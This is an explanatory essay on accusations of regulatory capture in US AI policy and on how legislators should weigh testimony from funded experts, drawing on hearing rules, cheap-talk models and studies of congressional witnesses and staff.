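# Accusations of capture and the weight of expert testimony in AI policy

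## The two camps and how their testimony reaches legislators

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), accusations of capture are claims that the experts who advise legislators speak for whoever pays them. Most of these accusations are American. Congress and the state legislatures employ few AI specialists, so members rely on outsiders to tell them what the systems can do, what might go wrong and what a rule would cost. Many of those outsiders' salaries come, directly or indirectly, from wealthy philanthropists or AI companies. Their advice now bears on actual bills. By September 2026, dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026).

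### Who the parties are

Two camps draw most of the accusations. One is the safety advocates, the researchers and organisations that press for rules against catastrophic AI risk. Philanthropists fund many of them. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, whose main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Many people in this camp belong to or sympathise with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Some also accept longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch, a critic of both ideas, defines as the view that far-future effects should dominate present decisions. On that view, lowering the chance of human extinction can matter more than building a hospital.

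The other camp is the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several of their leaders now ask for regulation. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers who ask for regulation can still disagree with others about which rules to adopt. Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York State Assembly, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. OpenAI replied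 that it had engaged with both parties and with statehouses across the country.

Venture investors oppose most AI rules. Their best-known voice is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's "AI czar" and later co-chaired the president's science and technology council. Sacks objects to fixed costs such as audits, which a large laboratory can spread over one family of models and a huge revenue but a business with a small custom model cannot. Safety advocates answer that small models have their own dangers, especially those that anybody can download and strip of safeguards. Investors also have a financial stake, since their startups would pay for compliance.

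Researchers who study the harms AI systems already cause, including discrimination and the exploitation of workers, distrust both camps. After an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, published a reply from the researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of language models. They wrote that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, was harsher in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, calling the industry's extinction warnings "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* makes the related argument that executives in other industries ask for more evidence of current harm, whereas AI executives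 point to a hypothetical future one.

Like the investors, these researchers are suspicious of the warnings, but they reject the investors' remedy because they want more regulation, aimed at transparency, accountability and labour practices. They do not dismiss safety as such. According to the AI Now Institute's *Featured Work*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated extinction claims in November 2026 and pointed to established methods of risk assessment.

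### Why Anthropic is accused from both directions

Anthropic faces both of the main accusations. In October 2025 Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025), and blamed it for state rules that hurt startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks made the same charge, that Anthropic is seeking a business advantage, against Amodei's proposals of November 2026.

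The other accusation is that Anthropic is an ally of the philanthropists. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026, written by a Trump political adviser who holds no post there. The adviser listed Amodei among the people who built the EA network and called the ties between the company and the movement "The Anthropic knot". One of those ties is the marriage of Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, to a man who once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. Both siblings deny belonging to the movement. In the same month, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI.

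The two accusations are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic's leaders warn of catastrophe to burden the company's rivals, they need not believe their own warnings, whereas if they warn out of ideology, they do believe them and would presumably accept rules that cost the company money. Someone could argue that the leaders are sincere and also find their beliefs convenient, but a legislator would then have to work out which motive lies behind each recommendation.

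Some people who take AI risk seriously are wary of Anthropic too. The safety-minded commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a bill the company had drafted was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have overridden.

### The routes, and who controls them

Hearings are the most visible route. Witnesses can testify before a committee of the House of Representatives only by invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), committee staff usually identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a formal letter, which may specify the points to address and the time allowed. Some committees try to hear every reasonable point of view, while others invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. Staff can also arrange the speaking order so that one witness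 rebuts another.

House rules entitle a committee's minority-party members to at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, if most of them ask before the hearing ends. They rarely invoke the rule formally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), because the majority usually agrees to invite their witnesses after some bargaining. When they do invoke it, the chair still sets the date, place and format, and the committee decides what testimony is pertinent. The Senate has a similar rule. An expert whom one party has dismissed can therefore often testify at the other's request, provided that the chair holds a hearing on the subject.

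At the hearing, each member has five minutes to question each witness. Afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, staff may summarise the testimony, draft further questions and prepare the transcript. A member who missed the hearing may read only the summary, which gives its writer considerable influence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rules require expert witnesses to disclose federal grants and contracts and payments from foreign governments, both their own and those of the institution they represent, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021). The House's witness form covers payments from the past 36 months. In January 2021 the House added a question about whether the witness is a fiduciary, such as a director, of an entity with a financial interest in the subject. The rule's list of payments doesn't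 include private foundation grants or company consulting fees, so the funding at the centre of the AI dispute comes out only if the fiduciary question reveals it, the witness volunteers it or somebody asks.

Staff briefings are less formal and harder to trace. Academics, lobbyists and advocates ask for meetings, and the staff of a member or committee decide whom to see. There is usually no transcript, so an outsider cannot tell whose explanation a member heard first.

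Fellowships place experts directly in policy offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy incubated, recruits people with technical training and teaches them policy work for about ten weeks. Fellows and host offices then interview each other, and Horizon pays the fellow during a placement of a year or two. Hosts have included both chambers of Congress, federal departments and think tanks such as Brookings, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable profile written for donors. Horizon decides who enters the pool of fellows, and the host picks from that pool and agrees on the work with the fellow.

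Critics complain that Open Philanthropy's network focuses on long-term risk and neglects current harm. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the institute takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. His response addresses the charge that donors give instructions, but it does not settle whether the choice of fellows tilts the advice. That choice could also tilt advice toward AI companies, because some fellows come straight from large AI firms. Zwetsloot replied that some former employees are critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

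Anyone can submit written comments or publish an open letter, but legislators can easily ignore both. A committee decides which supplementary documents go into its printed record, and no rule requires members to read an open letter, however eminent its signatories.

Drafting help is at the other extreme, since it can put an outsider's words directly into a bill. The member who introduces the bill has the final say over its text, but whoever supplies the first draft picks the definitions that everyone else then argues about. Anthropic's draft of autumn 2026 defined a catastrophic AI incident as one that causes 50 deaths or more, and it would have overridden some state laws. Both provisions drew a backlash, Curi reported, and a senior Anthropic policy official retreated from parts of the bill. However, landmark state laws, including California's, already used thresholds based on deaths.

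### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature serves the interest of a group it is meant to oversee, at the public's expense, because of that group's influence. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), though Stigler never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article. Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for cash, but cash attracts newcomers who want a share, so keeping rivals out is worth more. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry to its market.

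One of Stigler's examples is truck regulation. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Sacks's complaint about AI audits is similar, that a safety rule burdens competitors most. But Stigler also observed that small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them. When the government handed out oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received the largest shares relative to their size.

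Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. But almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things instead:

- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
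- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the special interest;
- action and intent by the interested group, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Motive does not satisfy the last requirement. If neighbours hear a son quarrel with his father days before the father is murdered, the police have reason to investigate the son but no grounds to convict him. The standard is so demanding that Carpenter and Moss find the industry's causal role hard to prove even in their best American candidate for capture, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that kept new airlines out of the market.

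Their concept of capture is also broader than Stigler's. Activists as well as firms can capture policy, for example when the activists value safety more than the public does. Capture can also weaken rules rather than create them, which they call "corrosive" capture. One of their examples is federal agencies using national authority to cancel state regulation. Opponents of AI rules can therefore be accused of capture just as advocates can.

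The public-interest requirement is the hardest to apply in AI policy. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes Congress has already passed. That works for an agency with a statute to apply, but it helps much less when the dispute is over whether to pass one.

People use the word "capture" for at least three complaints. A regulator is captured when it applies the law for the benefit of an interested group. A legislature's information is captured when one group supplies so much of what members know, or so many of the people who explain it to them, that members reach that group's conclusions even if they sincerely want to serve the public. A conflict of interest means only that a witness stands to gain if legislators accept the advice. The advice may still be correct, and the legislators may ignore it.

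Most accusers in the AI debate establish a conflict of interest and then claim something larger. Amodei has a commercial stake in the rules Congress writes. But by VandeHei and Allen's count, there were no new laws eleven weeks after his first call for oversight, so on Carpenter and Moss's test that call was at most an attempt at capture in Congress. Sacks alleges an actual effect in his complaint about the states, so he needs evidence of cause as well as motive.

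### What an accusation can change

None of this shows whether the accusations work. If a witness is accused of being a mouthpiece, a chair might not invite them, or might also invite an opponent. Members might spend their five minutes on the witness's donors or employer instead of the substance of the testimony. Staff might leave the testimony out of the summary, the committee report or the bill. The accusation might also have no effect.

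Some of these effects are easier to see than others. Transcripts record hostile questions, and an argument or definition can sometimes be traced from testimony to a bill, but invitations that a chair never sent leave no record. A lopsided witness list is weak evidence that an accusation influenced the choice, because a chair who already opposes regulation would pick sceptical witnesses anyway and might later cite the accusation as the reason.

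Legislators' public remarks should be read with the same care. Lawmakers of both parties told Curi in October 2026 that they had a low opinion of AI executives, but they gave different reasons. Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, called the industry out of touch with everyday Americans. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, had written to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Two Democrats gave reasons that had more to do with money. Representative Ro Khanna of California said that people cannot trust billionaires to make decisions that keep them safe, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted the party to make an issue of the AI industry's political money. Such dislike might lead a member to dismiss what an executive says about risk, or the member might complain to a reporter and still vote for the audit requirement.

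## How much a witness's funding should matter

A member who dismisses an executive's warning because of the executive's money may be reasoning well or badly. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have studied the general problem of advice from someone who knows more than the decision maker, wants a somewhat different outcome, and can say anything. Their work supports giving such advice less weight in most cases and no weight in a few.

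### What a biased adviser can still convey

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, such as how dangerous a technology is, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. If the receiver took exact reports at face value, the sender would have a reason to slant them, so exact reports cannot last. Instead, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth.

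Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The expert wants them 0.1 stricter. If the legislator believed precise figures, an expert who saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.1, the expert would add more, and the figures would soon be useless. But the expert can still credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The legislator then sets strictness at 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An expert who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no expert gains by using the wrong word. If the expert wanted rules 0.25 stricter, even "low" and "high" would not be credible, and the legislator could learn nothing from the expert.

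The legislator in this example knows the expert's bias exactly but still gets only a rough answer. Disclosure, such as the House's "Truth in Testimony" form, can therefore help members interpret testimony, but it can't by itself make that testimony more precise.

A committee weighing testimony has to consider what the witness knows as well as the witness's bias. In *Information and Influence* (Austen-Smith 1992), a lobbyist's credibility depends on how closely the lobbyist's preferences match the legislator's and how confident the legislator is that the lobbyist knows anything. Lobbyists in this model can prove that they have studied a question, for instance by showing the accounts for the research, but they cannot prove that they haven't. An AI company faces the same problem when it tells a committee that it does not know what its model can do, because members cannot easily distinguish ignorance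 from concealment.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, work out when a policy maker who mildly favours a project should ignore advice about it. Suppose the project's unknown payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the policy maker gets an extra 0.2 from going ahead. An adviser who personally loses 0.5 from the project will oppose it unless the payoff is above 0.5. When this adviser objects, the payoff averages −0.25, which outweighs the 0.2, so the policy maker should drop the project. An adviser who loses 0.7 will object in more cases, and the payoff in those cases averages only −0.15, so the policy maker should go ahead anyway. The second adviser is not lying and does know something about the payoff, but objects too readily for the objection to change the decision.

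Letterie and Swank then suppose that the policy maker also has to convince a parliament. The policy maker may then do better with an adviser whose leanings are closer to the median member's, even if that means getting less information. By the same logic, a committee chair could trust an accused expert completely and still invite someone else, because the expert no longer persuades the other members.

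### A worked example

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI risk is serious. An unbiased expert who studies it would warn 80% of the time if it is serious and 20% of the time if it is not. In 100 such cases, 20 would be serious and would produce 16 warnings. The other 80 would also produce 16. Half of all warnings would be right, so a warning lifts the legislator's belief from 20% to 50%.

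If there is also a 10% chance that the expert would warn regardless of the truth, the 20 serious cases produce 16.4 warnings on average and the 80 others produce 22.4, so a warning raises belief that a case is serious only to 42%. If that chance is 50%, the numbers are 18 and 48, and belief rises only to 27%. Discounting means giving testimony less weight because the witness might have said the same thing whether or not it was true. An accusation that moves the legislator's estimate of that chance from 10% to 50% therefore lowers belief after a warning by 15 points.

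Suspicion of an expert makes no difference if the expert says the risk is small. Someone who warns regardless would never say that, so the statement must have come from an expert who was reporting honestly. Belief falls to 6%, the same as if no one had suspected the expert.

| Chance the expert would warn regardless | Belief after a warning | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 6% |
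| 10% | 42% | 6% |
| 50% | 27% | 6% |
| 100% | 20% | never happens |

Even an accusation that completely discredits a warning only returns the legislator to their starting estimate of 20%. A warning that would have come whether or not the danger was real is not evidence either way, so the fact that the people giving it have rich donors is no reason to conclude that the risk is trivial.

Competence does little to make up for doubts about a witness's motives. Suppose an expert is never wrong when reporting honestly, but there is a 50% chance that they would issue a warning regardless of the truth. If the danger initially seemed 20% likely, their warning would raise that only to 33%. An opponent can therefore benefit from attacking a distinguished scientist's motives without disputing the science.

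The drop does not always change a vote. Austen-Smith distinguishes informative lobbying, which changes what a legislator believes, from influential lobbying, which changes what the legislator does. A member who supports an audit rule at any belief above 30% votes yes at 42% and no at 27%, so the accusation changes that member's vote. A member who needs only 10% would have voted yes before the expert spoke, and one who needs 60% would not have voted yes even for an unbiased expert.

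The chance that a witness would warn regardless of the evidence is hard to estimate. Funding disclosures don't include it, and it can differ greatly between two witnesses with the same donor. A grant that the donor can decline to renew next spring is a better reason for suspicion than one that ended years ago. If a witness has publicly changed position when the evidence changed, that is a reason for a low estimate, whoever pays. Legislators may not reason this way, and experiments on real legislators can test whether they do.

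### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is testimony that goes against the interests of the witness or the witness's funder, like the reassurance in the example. The same arithmetic applies to a company's expert who has a 50% chance of calling the risk small regardless of the evidence. A reassurance from that expert lowers belief to 14%, while an unbiased expert's would lower it to 6%. A warning from the company's expert raises belief to 50%, as much as an unbiased expert's would.

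The political scientist Randall Calvert made the general case for listening to biased sources in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). Calvert showed that, under reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should seek out advice that leans the way they already lean, even if that advice is no easier to get and has no special merit. A legislator inclined to reject audits, for example, will change course only on strong evidence, and a recommendation to audit is strong evidence when it comes from an adviser who also dislikes audits. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

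Testimony against interest is easy to identify for some witnesses in AI policy. A venture investor who endorsed audits for startups would be speaking against interest, as would a safety advocate who told a committee that a frightening new model was harmless. Frontier developers are harder to judge because people disagree about where their interests lie. In Sacks's view, warnings help Anthropic by burdening its rivals. Others could point out that warnings may also frighten customers and bring in rules that Anthropic would rather avoid.

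A legislator who can't settle this should give less weight to both warnings and reassurances from the company's expert. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the expert would warn regardless and a 25% chance that the expert would reassure regardless. A warning then raises the legislator's belief to 32% and a reassurance lowers it to 12%, and neither is as strong as a statement against interest.

The weight of a concession should depend on how much the witness gives up by making it. A company gives up little by issuing a general warning. It gives up more by accepting a specific rule, but if the rule burdens smaller rivals more, as Sacks says audits do, accepting it is not clearly against the company's interest. An offer that would hurt the company more than its rivals is much harder to dismiss as self-serving. Witnesses also know that candour impresses people, so a shrewd one may concede a small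 point to win trust on a large one.

### Witnesses who share a funder

Ten witnesses who say the same thing are less persuasive if they would all be wrong together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out by how much. If there are n witnesses, and r is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the group is worth as much as

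n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent witnesses. Ten witnesses with r = 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred would count as just under 2, and no number of them could ever reach it, so two truly independent witnesses are worth more than any crowd of this kind. Clemen and Winkler call such upper limits "remarkably low".

Experts' judgments are often highly correlated even when the experts have no donor in common. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies it cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. The judgments agree partly because the experts are estimating the same true value, so their errors may be less correlated than the judgments. Experts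 also agree because they read the same data, train in similar places and listen to each other.

A shared funder can make witnesses' views less independent. Groups that depend on grants from Coefficient Giving may hire from the same small pool of people and rely on the same few papers, and the funder may have chosen them for having similar views. A letter signed by ten of them should therefore count for more than a letter from one, but much less than ten times as much. The same applies to ten startups that oppose an audit rule because each would have to pay for the audit, and to trade associations with overlapping members. Frontier developers share a commercial interest in some questions, such as how much liability they bear for accidents, but compete on others. Their agreement should count for more on points where their interests conflict.

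A common donor does not determine r, though. One grantee might test models in a laboratory while another studies liability law. They could both be wrong, but probably not for the same reason. Broomell and Budescu also report an older finding by Robin Hogarth that adding an expert whose judgments are less correlated with the rest of the group can help more than adding the most accurate expert available. A committee that has already heard three safety advocates would often do better to hear a hospital's security chief than a fourth advocate.

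The formula deals with random errors, not a shared slant. If all ten witnesses exaggerate in the same direction, pooling their testimony cancels their individual mistakes but leaves the exaggeration intact. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (1999) modelled a decision maker who can consult two biased experts. They found that consulting both never helps if the experts lean the same way, but does help if they lean in opposite directions, unless both are extremists. The model assumes that each expert knows the truth perfectly, so a second expert has no mistakes to correct. Real experts do make mistakes, so a second like-minded witness is worth something. Still, the result supports the House practice of letting the minority party choose a witness.

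Committees may also have to choose between a friendly adviser and a knowledgeable one. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult an ally, who is less informed or may only repeat what the leader hears elsewhere, and a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. As that bias grows, the leader may first drop the ally to keep the informed adviser truthful, and drop the informed adviser only if the bias grows further. An engineer at a frontier developer is often in the informed adviser's position. On this analysis, a witness's conflict of interest is not automatically a reason to prefer another witness who has none.

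### Did the money come after the opinion?

Experts accused of capture often object that their donors chose them for opinions they already held. The same could be true of companies, which presumably like to hire people who believe in the product.

The objection is a good answer to the charge that a witness sold out, and publications from before the grant can support it. It is a weaker defense of the witnesses' combined testimony. Suppose 100 honest experts study the risk separately, with the accuracy assumed in the worked example. About 80 of them will warn if the risk is serious, and about 20 will if it isn't. A donor who wants to fund ten people who warn can find them in either case. Even if all ten testify sincerely, a legislator who knows how the donor chose them learns almost nothing from their warnings, and should still put the chance that the risk is serious near 20%. To learn what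 share of the 100 would warn, the legislator needs to ask experts whom the donor did not pick.

An expert's testimony deserves nearly full weight if the committee found the expert for reasons unrelated to funding and the expert published the same view before receiving any grant. It deserves less if the committee noticed the expert because a donor pays for a Washington office, even if the expert is just as sincere.

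Sincere conviction can also lead a witness to withhold evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who share the decision maker's goals and differ only in their prior beliefs. The further an adviser's opinion is from the decision maker's, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision maker should still choose an adviser whose opinion differs at least somewhat from their own. A committee can reduce the withholding by asking such a witness directly which findings point the other way.

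### When an attack on the witness is fair

Logic textbooks traditionally list the *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the person instead of the argument, as a fallacy. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton took a more lenient view. *Appeals to authority* (Walton 2012) describes the ad hominem attack as the opposite of the appeal to expert opinion, because it uses a person's standing to weaken a claim instead of strengthening it. If a committee accepts a claim partly because of who is making it, the witness's standing is already part of the argument, and an opponent may fairly challenge it.

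Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, evaluates expert opinion with critical questions: whether the person is a real expert, whether their expertise is in the right field, what exactly they asserted, whether they are personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence there is. Funding bears mainly on trustworthiness, and to some extent on agreement if the agreeing experts share a funder. A critic who raises only the donor leaves the other questions unanswered.

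The philosopher John Woods reaches a similar view in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*. He argues that an ad hominem raises a doubt about the other side's good faith, and that this is no fallacy as long as the conclusion is presumptive and provisional. The accuser should therefore be able to name an answer that would remove the doubt. "Who funds you, and would you lose the grant if you testified the other way?" passes this test. Calling someone a "doomer", a hostile label for people who think AI may kill or disempower humanity, fails it because no answer could remove the doubt.

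A witness's funding should matter more the more members have to take the testimony on trust. If an expert says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, nobody can check the figure. It is a judgment, so the donor is relevant to how far members should rely on it. If the same expert says a certain model wrote working attack software when given a certain prompt, others can check by running the prompt. Similarly, a member can check a claim that a bill's definition would cover a ten-person company by reading the bill. Answering either of these checkable claims by naming the donor is a fallacy. The donor matters only a little here, because a witness can choose which tests to report, and members can address this by asking for the tests that failed.

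Some evidence can be checked in principle, but not by the committee. For example, a frontier developer may be the only party that can run certain tests on an unreleased model. Until an outsider can repeat those tests, the committee should treat the results more like a judgment.

Checking also affects how honest witnesses are. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) models a lobbyist who always wants a policy change and can tell a politician that voters want it too. The politician can believe the claim or verify it at a cost. The lobbyist would have no reason to be truthful if the politician never checked, and the politician would have no reason to check if the lobbyist never bluffed, so the lobbyist bluffs some of the time and the politician checks some of the time. If the politician starts out 80% sure that voters oppose the change, and a check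 costs 20% as much as a wrong decision, the lobbyist bluffs in about 6% of the cases where voters are opposed. If a check costs 40% as much, the lobbyist bluffs in about 17% of those cases.

The size of the lobbyist's stake doesn't affect that calculation, but it does affect how often the politician checks. The politician checks a lobbyist who spends half of the potential gain on lobbying half the time, and one who spends a tenth of it nine times in ten. Rasmusen's lobbyist knows about public opinion rather than technology, but the same reasoning applies. A rich interest behind a witness is a reason to verify more. A committee with few technical staff finds claims harder to verify, so it should expect more bluffing from every witness.

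### The accuser's motives

Accusers usually have a stake as well: investors such as Sacks in stopping AI rules, and safety advocates in passing them.

Theories of competing lobbyists suggest when such people will speak up. David Austen-Smith and John Wright modelled two opposed groups trying to win over one legislator, who can check their claims and penalise a liar. In Rasmusen's summary, they concluded that lobbying helps the legislator and on average brings decisions closer to what voters want. Sloof (1997), in *Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote*, found and corrected a gap in their analysis, and most of the conclusions still held. Often only one group lobbies, typically the one that starts at a disadvantage, and the favoured group typically lobbies only to counteract it. But Sloof found that raising the groups' stakes can make the legislator less likely to decide correctly, whereas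 Austen-Smith and Wright had thought it would help. If accusations work like other counter-lobbying, a burst of them may mean that the other side's witnesses were beginning to have an effect.

In the worked example, the effect of an accusation depends on who makes it. The legislator starts with a 10% suspicion that the expert would warn regardless. A neutral investigator might accuse 90% of such experts but only 10% of honest ones. An accusation from this investigator raises the suspicion to 50%, and the expert's warning then lifts belief to 27% instead of 42%. A political opponent might accuse 90% of such experts and 80% of honest ones. An accusation from this opponent raises the suspicion only to 11%, and the warning still lifts belief to about 42%.

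Accusations from friends therefore count for more. When the safety-minded Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's draft bill, his criticism was harder to attribute to hostility than the same criticism from Sacks would have been. An attack from a known enemy could even help its target. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) starts from the observation that negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens the support of voters who already liked the candidate. Many scholars attribute this to motivated reasoning, but the paper shows that it can also arise in a model of rational voters. If an industry attacks only the experts who threaten it, a legislator who distrusts the industry could rationally take an attack as a recommendation.

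Members who distrust an accuser can give less weight to the accuser's judgment that money shaped the testimony, but that distrust is no reason to discount a list of grants with dates and amounts, because their staff can look up the grants no matter who compiled the list.

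## What studies show about how legislators judge experts

Staff who look up a witness's grants still have to decide how much they matter, and legislators may not discount testimony the way a careful reasoner would. Political scientists have studied how legislators treat experts by counting witnesses, surveying congressional aides and running experiments on state legislators. None of these studies tested how legislators react when an expert is accused of capture. They do show that how legislators receive an expert depends on the expert's employer, the legislator's party and how far the bill has advanced. Anyone who thinks an accusation changed legislators' minds has to rule out those factors first.

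### Whom committees invite

For *How Are Politicians Informed*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and the 755,540 witnesses who testified at them. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer. Federal officials made up 25%, business (companies, trade associations and farm groups) 17%, think tanks and universities together 8.5%, and nonprofits 7.5%. In the late 1970s, nearly 30,000 witnesses appeared before the House in a single two-year Congress. By the end of the period, Congress was hearing about a fifth as many witnesses as at the peak.

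Types of witnesses differ slightly in what they tell members. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis rather than anecdote in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Officials and researchers used the largest share of such words, and private citizens and religious representatives the smallest. The gap between officials and citizens was 32 words in testimony that averaged 1,923. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

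House committees invited officials, researchers and companies at higher rates when a hearing had no particular bill before it, and turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups when it did. Ban and colleagues think that a chair who hasn't committed to a bill wants to learn about the subject, while one who has wants to know whom the bill would affect and whether it can pass. An AI researcher therefore probably has the best chance of testifying early, before a committee takes up a bill. If a safety researcher speaks at a general hearing on AI but isn't invited to a later one on an audit bill, allies may blame an accusation of capture, but this pattern would explain it just as well.

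The finding closest to discounting concerns federal officials, whose share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points when the president and the House majority belonged to different parties. The share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, a large change for a group that averaged 9.3%. Officials' share fell mainly on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union addresses, with little difference on other issues. Officials presumably know as much about their programmes in both cases, so committees seem to be reacting to whom the officials work for. Witness counts cannot show whether members distrust what the officials would say or believe them but don't want to give the president's people a platform.

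In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that had advised Congress on scientific subjects since the 1970s. The House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology had asked it for far more reports than most other committees. Ban and colleagues compared these two committees with the others before and after the closure and found that the two committees' invitations to research witnesses fell by at least 24%, so they did not make up for the loss by inviting more outside scientists. The agency's staff had helped committees sort through competing expert opinions, and without them the committees may have struggled to identify suitable scientists. The same reform also cut committee staff across the House, which could explain some of the drop if the cuts hit these two committees harder.

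The episode suggests that committees need somebody to vouch for experts, and Congress now gets much of that help from outside. An accusation against an organisation that recommends or places experts could lead members to hear from fewer researchers, rather than from researchers with different funders. This is conjecture, because the 1995 change removed an agency rather than just damaging its reputation.

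Ban and colleagues recorded each witness's employer but not the witness's ideology or funding, an important limitation for the capture debate. They decided against estimating ideology from campaign donations because many witnesses and organisations never donate, and the organisations that do are unusually conservative. A computer scientist with a philanthropist's grant, one with a company's grant and one with neither all count as "research", so the data can't show whether a particular donor's name has ever kept a witness from being invited. In *Hearings on the Hill*, which covers the same span of hearings, Ban, Park and You conclude more broadly that partisan competition gives party leaders and interest groups openings to control what legislators hear.

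### What staff make of an interested source

Because so much testimony passes through staff, their biases can reach members who never attend a hearing. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed the most senior policy aides in congressional offices, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. They received responses from 101 aides in 91 offices, a response rate just under 10%. Democratic offices were over-represented (54% of the sample against 43% of senior aides), but the respondents otherwise resembled senior aides in general.

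Few aides would admit that a donor had changed their mind, so the researchers used a list experiment. Half the aides saw a list of four sources: a business representative, a union representative, an aide from their own party and an aide from the other party. They said how many of the four had led them to a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average count was 2.84 on the short list and 3.30 on the long one. The difference implies that about 45% of aides had developed a new perspective after speaking with a donor group.

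With so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from slightly below zero to about 98%. The question also doesn't isolate the effect of the money, because an aide who learned something useful from a trade association that happens to donate would have counted it. Aides given the short list counted an average of 2.84 of its 4 ordinary sources, which means that, on average, an ordinary source had changed the thinking of about 71% of aides. Donor groups, if anything, did worse. The experiment gives some reason to think that aides listen to people with an obvious financial tie to the office, but no reason to think that they listen to them more than to anyone else.

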